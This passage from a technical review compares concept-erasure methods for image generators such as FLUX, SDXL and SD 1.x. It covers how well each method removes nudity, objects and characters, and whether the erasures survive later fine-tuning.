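s = v(prompt)·Δ / ‖Δ‖

measures how far the user's velocity goes in that direction. If s is below a threshold τ, the software adds a correction of length γ(τ − s) along Δ. Otherwise it leaves the velocity alone.

Zhang and colleagues used γ = 3 and τ = −15. A prompt that scores −10 gets no correction. One that scores −40 gets a correction of 3 × 25 = 75 and ends at +35, well past neutral. The threshold is necessary because most of a velocity removes noise, whatever the prompt, and this part can give unrelated prompts a slightly negative score. When the researchers added Δ to every prompt without checking the score, NudeNet detections on FLUX.1 dev fell from 605 to 22, but FID rose from 21.3 to 41.5.

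With the threshold, DVE left 146 detections, fewer than any method in the earlier table. Zhang and colleagues took most of their comparison figures from the EraseAnything paper, so small gaps may come from differences in test setup. DVE's lead on objects is clearer. It cut the recognition rate for objects it was meant to erase from 88.3% to 3.3%, while accuracy on objects that should remain was 86.3%.

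DVE's extra predictions increased the time to generate an image from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps reduced this to 8.6 seconds but left 212 detections. Anyone who runs the model can switch DVE off, as with other run-time methods.

DVE has better evidence of transfer than most of the new methods. With the settings chosen for FLUX, it reduced detections on SD3.5 Medium from 277 to 77, a 72% reduction compared with 76% on FLUX. Changing the threshold τ to 0 reduced them further, to 41. This change lowered the CLIP score only from 31.7 to 31.3 on SD3.5, compared with 30.0 to 28.6 on FLUX, so the best threshold differs between models. It probably also depends on image size. Zhang and colleagues used images of 512 by 512 pixels. Doubling the height and width would quadruple the number of values in the latent, which should roughly double s, so a threshold of −15 would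 trigger corrections more often.

The DVE paper argues that the method wouldn't suit SD 1.x, because diffusion samplers add randomness at each step while flow matching follows a smooth path. But this argument is about the sampler, and SD 1.x can also run with a deterministic one. Software can also convert the model's noise predictions to velocities. Whether DVE would work on SD 1.x is therefore an open question.

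### Attraction and repulsion in GEM

GEM starts from EraseFlow, an earlier method that works on whole paths from noise to image. EraseFlow first generates a path from a safe prompt and then trains the model to give that path a high probability when the prompt is unsafe. Grebe and colleagues show that, for flow-matching models, this is approximately the same as matching velocities. One sampling step subtracts Δt times the velocity from the latent. If the result has a small Gaussian uncertainty with variance σ², the log probability of taking the safe step is

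−(Δt² / 2σ²) ‖v̂(c) − v\*(ĉ)‖² + constant

where c is the unsafe prompt and ĉ the safe one. Making the safe path more probable therefore means bringing the two velocities closer together. When they replaced EraseFlow's loss with this simpler one, the results were similar: 36.3% of images on one set of risky prompts were unsafe, compared with 36.7%. So even a method with a very different theory comes down to the kind of prediction matching that researchers already used on SD 1.x.

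GEM adds a push away from the unsafe prediction. It measures two distances,

d_safe = ‖v̂(c) − v\*(ĉ)‖ and d_unsafe = ‖v̂(c) − v\*(c)‖

and minimises max(0, d_safe − η d_unsafe). With η = 1, which Grebe and colleagues used for nudity, the loss reaches zero once the new prediction is as close to the safe velocity as to the unsafe one. On a straight line between the two, that is halfway. A larger η strengthens the push but also lets training stop sooner, at a third of the way for η = 2.

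The method trains only on the early steps of generation (ten for nudity, five for people and characters) and handles them in parallel. Erasing nudity from FLUX.1 dev took three and a half minutes, compared with 32 minutes for ESD. The share of unsafe images fell from 20.2% to 6.8% on the I2P prompts and from 51.6% to 19.6% on the risky prompts. With EraseFlow, the shares were 9.8% and 36.7%.

For removing fictional characters from FLUX, UCE, a closed-form edit from the SD 1.x period, worked better than GEM, even though it hardly reduced nudity in the same study. Both methods removed Son Goku almost completely, but the model could still draw three other characters 95.3% of the time with UCE, compared with 77.0% with GEM. The recognition rate for Naruto, another anime character, fell to 34% with GEM.

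Evidence from a second backbone is limited. Grebe and colleagues erased one character, Stitch, from Stable Diffusion 3.5. He then appeared in 2 of 100 images, while the average for three other characters was 90%, close to the 93% on FLUX. This is encouraging for characters but doesn't show whether GEM's much larger advantage on nudity would carry over.

### Training on the finished image

ESD, EraseAnything and GEM all adjust the model's predictions at single steps. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, compare only the finished results, before the decoder turns them into pixels. If G(x, c) is the result of the whole generation process from noise x and prompt c, and G\* is the original model's result, the loss is

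‖G(x, c) − G\*(x, ∅)‖² + β‖G(x, n) − G\*(x, n)‖²

where n is a neutral prompt. The first term makes the unwanted prompt produce what an empty prompt would have produced, and the second preserves everything else. The network can take any route to the right final image, which should require smaller changes.

Minimalist leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns which neurons to switch off in the feed-forward and normalisation layers, so it doesn't depend on cross-attention. Training has to trace the effect of each weight back through every generation step. To save memory, it stores only the latent after each step and repeats the other calculations when needed.

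Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on FLUX.1 schnell because they had limited computing power. Nudity in images from ordinary prompts on the subject fell from 64% to 4%, while ESD reduced it to 22%. Guns, knives and drugs were harder to remove, falling from 100% to 43%.

The choice of layers to mask made a large difference. Masking only feed-forward layers left nudity in 58% of images, only normalisation layers in 28%, and both in 4%. The method offers no way to predict that combination, so a developer would probably have to search again on another backbone. The Minimalist paper shows only example images for SDXL. When DVE's developers ran Minimalist on FLUX.1 dev, detections on the I2P prompts fell by only 40%, from 605 to 362, even though dev and schnell are versions of the same model.

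### Rotating queries and keys

*SafeRoPE* (2026) builds on rotary position embedding (RoPE), which FLUX uses and SD 1.x does not. RoPE encodes each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. SafeRoPE adds another rotation in the attention heads that matter most for safety. For each of these heads, it collects queries and keys from unsafe prompts and uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of their variation. During generation, it projects each query or key onto those directions to get a risk score, then rotates the vector by an amount that depends on the score.

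Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so it should disturb the network less than deleting part of the vector. The rotation must depend on risk because the method can alter attention only where tokens receive different rotations. If the same rotation R applied to every query and key, (Rq)·(Rk) would equal q·k and attention wouldn't change.

SafeRoPE needs attention with rotary position encodings, whereas UCE needs cross-attention layers with fixed text vectors. SD3 encodes positions differently, by adding them to the image patches at the start, so even moving SafeRoPE from FLUX to SD3 would require changes.

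### CeFlune on five backbones

Li and colleagues designed their method, CeFlune, to work on both U-Nets and transformers. It tests every linear layer in the network for involvement in a concept. CeFlune generates images with the concept as the prompt and again with an empty prompt, and records how strongly each layer responds at each step. It averages the responses over 60 random starts, which gives each layer one sequence per prompt. If the two sequences show no significant correlation, CeFlune selects that layer for training. For the parachute concept on SD 1.4, it selected six layers containing about 1% of the model's weights.

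CeFlune then trains these layers towards a target similar to ESD's, with extra losses that limit other changes to the prediction and bring the layers' responses closer to those for an empty prompt. The selection improved erasure on SD 1.4, where average erasure accuracy was 96.8% with the selected layers, compared with 67.1% for the same number of random layers and 74.5% for random layers with about as many weights. But a lack of significant correlation doesn't prove that a layer treats the prompts differently. The test also has less data when a model uses fewer steps, so CeFlune may then select more layers even if they don't treat the prompts differently.

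The average erasure accuracy for the same six concepts on each backbone was as follows.

| Backbone | Denoiser | Erasure accuracy after CeFlune (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | U-Net | 96.8 |
| SD 2 | U-Net | 76.8 |
| SDXL | U-Net | 74.6 |
| SD3 | Transformer | 96.8 |
| FLUX.1 dev | Transformer | 93.2 |

The two lowest results are for SD 2 and SDXL, both of which use U-Nets. If the move from U-Nets to transformers were the main obstacle, SD3 and FLUX should have the lowest results. SD 2's result is particularly hard to explain this way because SD 2 resembles SD 1.4 more than any other model in the table does, with a similar cross-attention U-Net and a single CLIP-type text encoder.

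The choice of prompts doesn't explain the low scores either. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which SD 1.4 produced the concept in all five trial images. Other models may fail to produce the concept from those prompts even before erasure, which raises their scores. Unaltered SD3 scored 31.4%, compared with 14.2% for SD 1.4. The choice of prompts should have raised the scores of SD 2 and SDXL too.

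In Wang and colleagues' tests, ESD removed cats and castles more thoroughly from SDXL than from SD 1.4, so SDXL isn't generally harder to edit. The cause may be how CeFlune interacts with these two models, such as a poor choice of layers or a training length that suits SD 1.4 better. It's hard to be more specific with only five models and one method.

Li and colleagues measured damage to related concepts only on SD 1.4. When CeFlune erased Van Gogh's style from that model, a classifier's failure rate at recognising five other artists' styles in generated images rose from 6.2% to 22.8%. ESD damaged related concepts on FLUX much more than its erasure accuracy and the results on unrelated controls suggested, and CeFlune could have the same problem.

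### What developers suppress before release

Developers of image models also try to prevent unwanted content themselves. They can filter the training data, and Fan and colleagues give SD 2 as an example, saying that the filtering was costly and noticeably reduced the model's performance. Developers can also train the model not to produce particular content, as Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.1 Kontext.

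The effects of such choices are easiest to see in the unaltered models. On the same I2P prompts, NudeNet found 277 body parts in SD3.5 Medium's images and 605 in FLUX.1 dev's. FLUX also produces few recognisable artistic styles, as the UCE tests showed. When DVE's developers asked FLUX.1 dev for paintings in the styles of Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso, a style classifier never ranked the right artist first. Minimalist's developers detected the requested style in 37% of FLUX.1 schnell's images and suspected that someone had already removed many styles from the model.

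That is possible, but vague captions in the training data could have had the same effect. Either way, an erasure method has little left to remove. Minimalist reduced the 37% to 1%, but even ESD, which performed poorly on objects with the same model, reduced it to 4%.

### FLUX.1 dev as the next standard test

Of the 22 other erasure methods that Li and colleagues list, 19 have published results or code for SD 1.x, 5 for FLUX and 1 for SD3. Methods designed for newer models now usually target FLUX.1.

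| Method | Main backbone | Other backbones |
|---|---|---|
| EraseAnything | FLUX.1 dev | None |
| EraseAnything++ | FLUX.1 dev | Open-Sora 2.0, a video model |
| DVE | FLUX.1 dev | SD3.5 Medium, for nudity |
| GEM | FLUX.1 dev | SD3.5, for one character |
| Minimalist | FLUX.1 schnell | SDXL, example images only |
| CeFlune | SD 1.4 and SD3 | SD 2, SDXL and FLUX.1 dev |

The video result is some evidence that the method works more widely. Fan and colleagues extended the losses in EraseAnything++ to cover whole clips, and on Open-Sora the method lowered the share of frames with nudity from 58.6% to 17.3% for one set of prompts. But Open-Sora has the same training objective as FLUX and also uses T5, so the experiment tests transfer from images to video more than transfer to a different kind of model.

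FLUX.1 dev is closer to current models than SD 1.4 is, but its built-in guidance and lack of recognisable artists' styles make it an unusual test model. Its successor, FLUX.2, no longer uses CLIP, so methods that depend on how FLUX.1 encodes text may need further changes. DVE's developers tested their method on SD3.5 Medium without changing the settings they had used for FLUX. Testing other methods this way would at least show how much of their success depends on tuning for FLUX.

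## Whether an erasure survives later fine-tuning

People who download an open image model often train it further, and this can bring back a concept that the developer erased. On SD 1.x, training on a few photographs of a dog is sometimes enough. Most defences that make an erasure last longer were developed for SD 1.x, although two also have results on SDXL. The limited evidence on FLUX suggests that ordinary customisation undoes erasures less often there, but that deliberate attempts to restore a concept still succeed.

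### Benign fine-tuning and relearning

Once a model's weights are public, benign fine-tuning and deliberate relearning call for different precautions. Someone who fine-tunes the model on pictures of their dog has no reason to expect it to produce nudity afterwards, and may share the result without checking. A website that fine-tunes models for its customers can reject nude training pictures, but that won't help if fine-tuning on harmless pictures undoes the erasure.

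Relearning is harder to prevent because the user can teach the model the erased concept like any other new subject. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, doubt that perfect resistance is possible. Such resistance would also be of little use for SD 1.4, since anyone can download the original weights. It matters more for a new model whose developer erases a concept before the first release.

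In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) erased nudity from SD 1.4 with several methods, trained copies of each erased model for 300 steps on either harmless or nude images, and measured how often they then produced nudity from I2P prompts. With ESD-u, the rate rose from 6.3% to 14.8% after training on harmless images and to 53.5% after training on nude images. With UCE, it rose from 16.9% to 26.8% and 57.7%. RECE, which repeats the UCE edit several times, held up best, rising from 4.9% to 7.7% and 22.5%.

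The rates move in steps of 0.7 points, which suggests that each test used about 142 images, so ESD-u's count of nude images rose from roughly 9 to 21 after benign fine-tuning. The sample is small, but other researchers have found much larger effects from this kind of fine-tuning.

### Erased concepts that return on SD 1.x

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, found that erased concepts came back even when they trained the model on general or unrelated prompts. In one test, they erased golf balls from SD 1.4 and then trained the model on ten other subjects in turn, with 50 pictures of each. They used a classifier to remove any pictures that contained a golf ball. After the training, the share of generated images containing golf balls rose from 0% to 54% with ESD-u, from 0% to 46% with SalUn, from 0% to 15% with MACE, and from 1% to 11% with UCE.

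Some of this training was related to golf balls. The ten subjects included golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges and miniature golf, as well as yoga mats and piano keyboards. Their order matters because golf balls had already returned to 34% of ESD-u's images after four subjects. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives the order as increasing similarity to golf balls in one place and increasing distance from them in another. The result is strong evidence that unrelated training is enough to undo the erasure if the piano keyboards and yoga mats came first, but much weaker evidence if the golf clubs did.

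In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues call the effect concept resurgence. They tested seven erasure methods on SD 1.4 and SD 2.1. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased automobiles, ships and birds and then trained the model on other objects. The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier still recognised the erased concepts on SD 1.4.

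| Method | Celebrities, before → after training | Objects, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

Fine-tuning undid almost all of the object erasure done with ESD and EraseDiff. Some models also generated erased objects that users hadn't requested, such as an automobile in response to a prompt for an airplane.

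UCE did far better than the retraining methods. The erased celebrities hardly returned even when Suriyakumar and colleagues later trained only the cross-attention layers, which are the only layers UCE edits. This suggests that UCE doesn't last merely because later training leaves those layers mostly alone. They suspect it lasts because it maps a name directly to a more general term, such as "a person". Training on pictures of other celebrities would then do little to change what that name produces.

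UCE's persistence on celebrities doesn't extend to nudity, which prompts can evoke in many ways without naming it. In Gao, Pang and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on harmless data raised UCE's nudity rate by about ten points. Li, Xiong and colleagues, in *Erased but Recoverable*, found a larger rise on SD 1.5, from 28% to 54%, after fine-tuning on four photographs of a dog.

### Why unrelated training can undo an erasure

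It isn't obvious why pictures of one celebrity should restore another. Suriyakumar and colleagues study the question in a much simpler model, in which the denoiser multiplies the noisy image by a matrix W. The noisy image is

zₜ = √a x₀ + √(1 − a) ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε the noise and a the share of the image that remains. Training minimises the average of ‖Wzₜ − ε‖². Let P be the projection onto the directions that carry the erased concept. They treat a successful erasure as PW = 0, which means that the model predicts no noise in those directions.

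They conclude that the concept must return to some degree if the new training's gradients overlap at all with the forgotten directions. Their proof gives a lower bound on the gradient in those directions:

‖P∇‖ ≥ 2√(1 − a) √γ

γ measures the smallest overlap among the directions in the new gradients. If even one direction has no overlap, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. So the bound doesn't support the conclusion that any overlap is enough.

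In such a simple model, though, the gradient can be calculated exactly. Averaged over the noise, it is

P∇ = −2√(1 − a) P

The new images don't appear in this formula because a model that predicts no noise in some directions makes an error there on every image, so any further training starts to correct it. The new images do affect what the model learns in those directions. If they vary there, the model learns to treat part of the input there as image content. If they don't, it learns to remove everything there as noise, and the concept remains erased.

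This fits the experiments fairly well, since other celebrities' faces vary in many of the same ways as the erased ones. Real erasures are more complicated, but many of them make the denoiser worse at its original task, and later training can correct that error. The same applies to a model that predicts velocity, so flow matching alone shouldn't protect an erasure in FLUX.

### Rehearsing the user's training

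A developer can simulate later training during the erasure and adjust the released weights so that this training restores less. Meta-unlearning does this for relearning. At each step, the software makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it on images F of the erased concept. If θ stands for the weights before this rehearsal and θ′ for the weights after it, the additional loss is

−L(θ′; F) − ζ[L(θ′; R) − L(θ; R)]

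where L is the ordinary denoising loss, R is a set of images that the model should still be able to make, and ζ sets the weight of the second part. Minimising the first part makes the copy bad at the erased concept even after the rehearsal. Minimising the second makes relearning damage the model's other abilities.

For a single small training step of size τ, the loss is approximately

−L(θ; F) + τ‖g_F‖² + τζ g_F·g_R

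where g_F and g_R are the gradients for the two sets of images. The middle term favours a small gradient for the erased concept, so relearning starts slowly. The last term favours gradients that point in opposing directions. Suppose that g_F = (1, 0) and g_R = (−0.6, 0.8). A step that lowers the loss on F by τ would then raise the loss on R by 0.6τ.

Gao, Pang and colleagues wanted relearning nudity to damage related concepts such as "woman", because they thought these concepts make relearning easier. They call this damage self-destruction. After one step of relearning, a prompt for a woman produced a picture with no human features. Over the next eleven steps, the model partly recovered its ability to draw women.

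Meta-unlearning slowed relearning but didn't stop it. After 300 steps of training on nude images, ESD-u with meta-unlearning had a nudity rate of 38.0%, compared with 53.5% for ESD-u alone. The proportional reduction was larger after harmless training, with a rate of 4.2% instead of 14.8%. With UCE, meta-unlearning lowered the rate from 57.7% to 43.0% after relearning and from 26.8% to 4.2% after harmless training. Part of the benefit comes from stronger initial erasure, because meta-unlearning had already reduced UCE's rate from 16.9% to 1.4% before any further training.

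All these figures are for SD 1.4. For SDXL, Gao, Pang and colleagues show sample images covering nudity, cartoon characters and painters' styles. In these samples, fine-tuning brought back the erased concepts after ordinary erasure but not after meta-unlearning. This is encouraging, but the samples are too few to establish how often meta-unlearning works.

### ResAlign

Li, Gu and colleagues designed ResAlign mainly for benign fine-tuning. Its loss is

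H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ′) − H(θ)]

H is the negative of the denoising loss on harmful images, so it is low when the model is bad at producing them. IMMA, an earlier method for immunising image models against malicious adaptation, used the same measure. The bracket measures how much harmful ability returns when simulated fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ′. R here penalises changes to the model's predictions for ordinary prompts. *GIFT* (2025) proposes another form of immunisation, which also aims to retain safe concepts.

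To reduce the bracket, the software needs to know how a change to the released weights would affect the fine-tuned ones. Tracing this through every training step takes a lot of memory. ResAlign instead treats fine-tuning as a compromise between fitting the user's data D and staying close to the released weights:

θ′ = the w that minimises L(w; D) + ‖w − θ‖² / 2γ

with γ set to 1. Take a model with one weight, and suppose that the user's data pull it towards a value b with strength h, so that L = (h/2)(w − b)². The result is

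θ′ = (θ + hb) / (1 + h)

If h = 0.5, moving the released weight by 1 moves the fine-tuned weight by 0.67. If h = 9, the same change moves the fine-tuned weight by only 0.1, because the user's data almost completely determine its final value. An erasure should therefore last longest in weights that the user's data hardly affect. For a real model, the software estimates these effects in five rounds of approximation, without storing the steps of the simulated training.

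Li, Gu and colleagues also vary the rehearsal's images, learning rate, training length and optimiser, and switch between LoRA and training all the weights. This variety accounts for most of the benefit. In their test on SD 1.4, the nudity rate after benign fine-tuning was 22.7% without rehearsal and 18.3% with a fixed rehearsal. It fell to 3.2% when they varied the images and to 1.9% when they also varied the training settings.

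To compare ResAlign with older methods, each erased model was trained for 200 steps on ordinary images from one of two collections, DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB. The table gives the percentage of SD 1.4 images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that contained nudity.

| Method | Before training | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
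| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| LCFDSD | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn trains a model to withstand hostile prompts, and the model produced little nudity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, however, it did worse than a model erased with plain ESD. Resistance to hostile prompts is therefore a poor predictor of whether an erasure will last.

LCFDSD did no better than ESD, although Pan, Gao and colleagues designed it to resist harmful training (*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*). It also damaged ordinary images badly, raising FID from 16.9 to 47.2, while ResAlign raised it only to 18.2. The table shows the version of LCFDSD that left less nudity.

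Li, Gu and colleagues also measured ResAlign's performance on SDXL. Before further training, 3.3% of images contained nudity. LoRA training raised this to 4.4% with DreamBench++ and 5.9% with DiffusionDB. The corresponding rates on SD 2.0 were 0.4%, 3.1% and 7.8%. On two community models, AnythingXL and PonyDiffusion, the rate stayed below 9%.

These rates are low, but the comparison doesn't include unaltered SDXL or any other erasure method applied to SDXL. ResAlign may have protected the erasure, or this amount of LoRA training might not have undone a simpler erasure either.

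ResAlign doesn't need a U-Net, since its loss requires only a model that developers can train by gradient descent. Memory could be a problem on FLUX.1, because the method needed about 56 GB at its peak on SD 1.4, and FLUX.1 has around 14 times as many parameters. A developer could save memory by simulating only LoRA fine-tuning, but the erasure might then be less likely to survive when users train all the weights.

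### SHACE and stable attention heads

SHACE, a method by Li, Xiong and colleagues, restricts where the model stores the erasure. Attention layers divide their work among several heads, each with its own query, key and value weights. SHACE identifies heads in the cross-attention layers that change little during ordinary fine-tuning and keeps their weights fixed while it erases the concept.

To find these heads, the researchers train the unaltered model on everyday subjects such as dogs, backpacks and toy cars. They use DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, another method for teaching a model new subjects. For each head, they find the eight main directions of its output before training, U₀, and after training, U₁. The similarity is

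‖U₀ᵀU₁‖² / 8

which is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common. They also measure changes in the size of the output, then select the 30 steadiest heads. The erasure itself uses a target like ESD's, with extra guidance from images and varied prompts.

The reasoning behind SHACE conflicts with the one-weight example for ResAlign, in which an erasure lasted longest where later training had little effect. By that logic, stable heads would be a good place to store an erasure. Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that they are a poor place because, after fine-tuning erased models, they found that the stable heads' outputs were closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs were. But the stable heads' outputs may already have been closer before fine-tuning, if the erasure had changed them less.

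In the main test, guns were erased from SD 1.5, and the model was then trained on four photographs of a dog for 200 steps. The table shows the percentage of gun prompts that still produced a gun.

| Method | Before training | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

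Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 images per test. If so, fine-tuning with DreamBooth raised the number of images containing guns from 1 to 12 for ESD, from 2 to 4 for ResAlign, and from 0 to 3 for SHACE. ESD's erasure of guns clearly did not survive, but SHACE produced only one fewer gun image than ResAlign after DreamBooth. The gap was larger for nudity, where the rate after DreamBooth was 6% with SHACE and 14% with ResAlign. But ResAlign's rate was already 12% before DreamBooth, so its erasure was weaker from the start and hardly faded.

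Li, Xiong and colleagues also tested whether it matters which heads are frozen. With no heads frozen, guns reappeared in 34% of images after DreamBooth. Freezing the 30 most stable heads reduced this to 6%, while freezing 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones reduced it to 4%. So freezing some heads helps a lot, but on ordinary prompts it doesn't seem to matter which ones.

After DreamBooth fine-tuning on the dog photographs, hostile prompts succeeded 16% of the time with the stable heads frozen, compared with 42% with random heads frozen and 38% with the least stable heads frozen. Most of that difference existed before the fine-tuning, when the rates were 10%, 34% and 28%. Choosing the stable heads seems to have improved the initial erasure more than its persistence.

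SHACE was tested only on SD 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, where guns appeared in 8%, 6% and 2% of images after DreamBooth. All three models have U-Nets with cross-attention and a single text encoder, so these results are weak evidence about newer designs. A developer would also have to choose again which attention heads to freeze for each backbone. In FLUX, the same heads process text and image tokens together, and freezing them could make the initial erasure harder.

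Li, Xiong and colleagues do not guarantee that SHACE stops a model from relearning an erased concept. Their results concern users who want to generate pictures of their own dog, and they found that SHACE leaves the model about as easy for those users to customise as before.

### Fine-tuning an erased FLUX model

Schechter and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection*, looked for the same problem in FLUX by fine-tuning models after applying their own erasure method, ARCE, and several others. They found that erased concepts "did not reliably reappear", though this wording allows that some sometimes did. They left the comparison out of the main paper because the effect was weaker than earlier work on U-Nets had led them to expect. They don't give the other methods' results, so readers can't calculate how much weaker it was.

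The figures they do publish come from a different test. ARCE leaves FLUX's weights unchanged and adds an extra token to each attention layer. The token's trained key draws attention away from the erased word and towards the token, which carries the value of a neutral word, such as "person" for Spiderman. Schechter and colleagues trained these keys on the original FLUX.1 dev and added them to FLUX models that had already gone through LoRA training on other images.

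For ten concepts, ARCE scored 0.194 on the fine-tuned models, compared with 0.20 for the same categories on the original. Schechter and colleagues call this score "erasure accuracy", but they treat low values as a success, so it is presumably the share of images in which a classifier still finds the concept. The result is useful for a company that runs customised models on its own machines, because it can train one eraser for all of them. But the LoRA training had finished before they added the eraser, so the test doesn't show whether an erasure in the weights would survive later fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the model can also leave the eraser out.

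Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Score Relearning* that directed training brought back much of the nudity, strictly defined, that six erasure methods had removed. On FLUX.1 dev, the average rate was 7.60% before this training and 50.47% after it. On SD 1.4, it was 8.60% before and 40.29% after.

Erasures in FLUX could survive most benign fine-tuning and still fail under relearning. An erased model may retain much of its information about a concept. Training on that concept can use this information, while training on pictures of a dog would do so only by accident. ESD-u showed the same difference on SD 1.4, where training on nude images restored far more nudity than harmless training did. Schechter and colleagues' observation is therefore no reason to expect erasures in FLUX to withstand relearning.

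Even if benign fine-tuning often undoes erasures on SD 1.x and seldom does so on FLUX, FLUX's architecture may not be the cause, because the kind of training also matters. In the gun test on SD 1.5, DreamBooth brought guns back in 24% of ESD's images, while LoRA did so in only 6%. If the FLUX tests used only LoRA, that may partly explain why fewer erasures were undone.

Whether an erasure survives could also depend on which part of the model was edited. Some methods for FLUX edit only the text encoders, as HiRM does with CLIP. If a user then trains only the denoiser, the edited encoder does not change. The denoiser could still learn to produce the concept from the altered text vectors, but training on unrelated pictures is unlikely to cause this.

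A fair comparison would apply the same erasure and the same kind of fine-tuning to both backbones, and continue until both models had learned the new subject equally well. Matching the number of steps isn't enough, since 200 steps might teach SD 1.5 a new dog and barely change FLUX. Li, Xiong and colleagues checked how well SD 1.5 had learned its new subject by comparing the generated dogs with the reference photographs. Similarity was 0.909 with SHACE and 0.899 with the unaltered model, so SHACE hadn't kept guns out simply by preventing the model from learning. Without the same check on FLUX, an erasure could appear to survive only because the fine-tuning had little effect.

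## Why tests of the same method disagree

In Wang and colleagues' tests, ESD removed single objects from FLUX about as thoroughly as from SD 1.4. When Deng and colleagues used ESD to remove ten objects from FLUX, however, a classifier still recognised the objects in 86% of images, down from 89% before the erasure. Both results could be correct, because the tests differed in much more than the choice of objects.

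### Ten objects at once

Deng and colleagues erased all ten objects from a single copy of each model, generated 500 images per object and checked them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They compared their own method, AVCE, with eight older ones. AVCE searches for other text vectors that produce the unwanted concept. It then edits and fine-tunes the weights that bring text into the image and those that connect different parts of the image. Among the older methods, SPM attaches a small adapter for each concept, and Sculpting Memory retrains a changing selection of weights.

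The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier still recognised the object, along with FID on ordinary prompts.

| Method | SDXL, still recognised | SDXL, FID | FLUX, still recognised | FLUX, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.23 | 11.92 | 89.45 | 11.05 |
| ESD | 77.83 | 13.87 | 86.24 | 12.95 |
| SPM | 68.43 | 14.14 | 83.51 | 13.24 |
| MACE | 64.34 | 14.53 | 79.82 | 13.58 |
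| Sculpting Memory | 64.56 | 14.76 | 81.25 | 13.72 |
| UCE | 0 | 37.42 | 77.43 | 14.85 |
| RECE | 0 | 35.68 | 75.68 | 14.52 |
| STEREO | 72.15 | 15.02 | 82.35 | 14.15 |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.32 | 15.39 | 80.54 | 14.36 |
| AVCE | 8.15 | 14.87 | 16.32 | 13.92 |

On SDXL, UCE and RECE seem to have removed everything only because the edits wrecked the model. FID roughly tripled, and the CLIP score fell from 31.6 to about 22. When an image shows nothing recognisable, a classifier won't detect a church in it. Deng and colleagues treat both results as failures, but a ranking based only on the first column of numbers would put UCE and RECE first.

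On FLUX, the same two methods left more than three-quarters of the images recognisable and raised FID only to about 15. An edit that destroys SDXL but barely affects FLUX is probably not doing the same thing in both models.

### One object or ten

Two other teams have tested ESD and UCE on FLUX with the same classifier. Zhang and colleagues, who developed double projections, used all ten objects. A different group also cited as Zhang and colleagues, who developed Differential Vector Erasure (DVE), used nine of them. The next table again shows how often, in per cent, the classifier still recognised the objects. The DVE rows average the results for single objects and for groups of three.

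| Test on FLUX | Erased at once | Before | After ESD | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVE, nine objects | 1 | 84.4 | 15.6 | – |
| DVE, groups from the same nine | 3 | 83.3 | 18.6 | – |
| Double projections, ten objects | 1 | 90.6 | – | 23.9 |
| AVCE, ten objects | 10 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 77.4 |

DVE's developers generated only 20 images per object, but 180 images are enough to distinguish 16% from 86%, so chance doesn't explain the conflict. The choice of objects or classifier doesn't explain it either.

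The number of objects erased doesn't seem to explain why the tests disagree about erasure, because ESD erased three objects almost as well as one. But across all twelve objects in the DVE tests, accuracy on the objects that should have remained fell from 83.3% when ESD erased one object to 67.2% when it erased three.

*Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for this explanation on SD 1.4. It mainly studies attacks, but it also reports how well erasure works on clean models. When ESD erased one celebrity at a time, a face classifier still recognised the person in less than 4% of images. When ESD erased five celebrities together, the average was 32%, with individual rates from 10% to 73%. UCE and MACE erased the same five people with averages below 1%.

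The results for RECE and UCE also help to explain the collapse on SDXL. With RECE, accuracy on the celebrities meant to be kept was 71% after erasing one person and 20% after erasing five. With UCE, it was still 90% after erasing five. Braun and colleagues had given UCE a list of 1,000 celebrities to preserve, whereas Deng and colleagues don't mention giving it one. They say AVCE has a list because text vectors share a large common component, so without one, their edit would also weaken the model's response to unrelated prompts. If they ran UCE without a list, making ten edits at once could have had the same effect.

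In the same study, ESD and UCE worked much better on SDXL when nudity was the only target. ESD cut NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts from 694 to 317, and UCE cut them to 354, with no reported collapse. This suggests that the problem was the ten-object task rather than SDXL, although nudity and golf balls are very different targets.

Training time might matter too. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD for 1,000 steps on one concept. Dividing those steps among ten objects would leave 100 for each. AVCE's fine-tuning runs for 500 steps with four objects per step, so it trains on each object about 200 times on average, and more often on the harder ones. Deng and colleagues don't report how many steps ESD used for each object.

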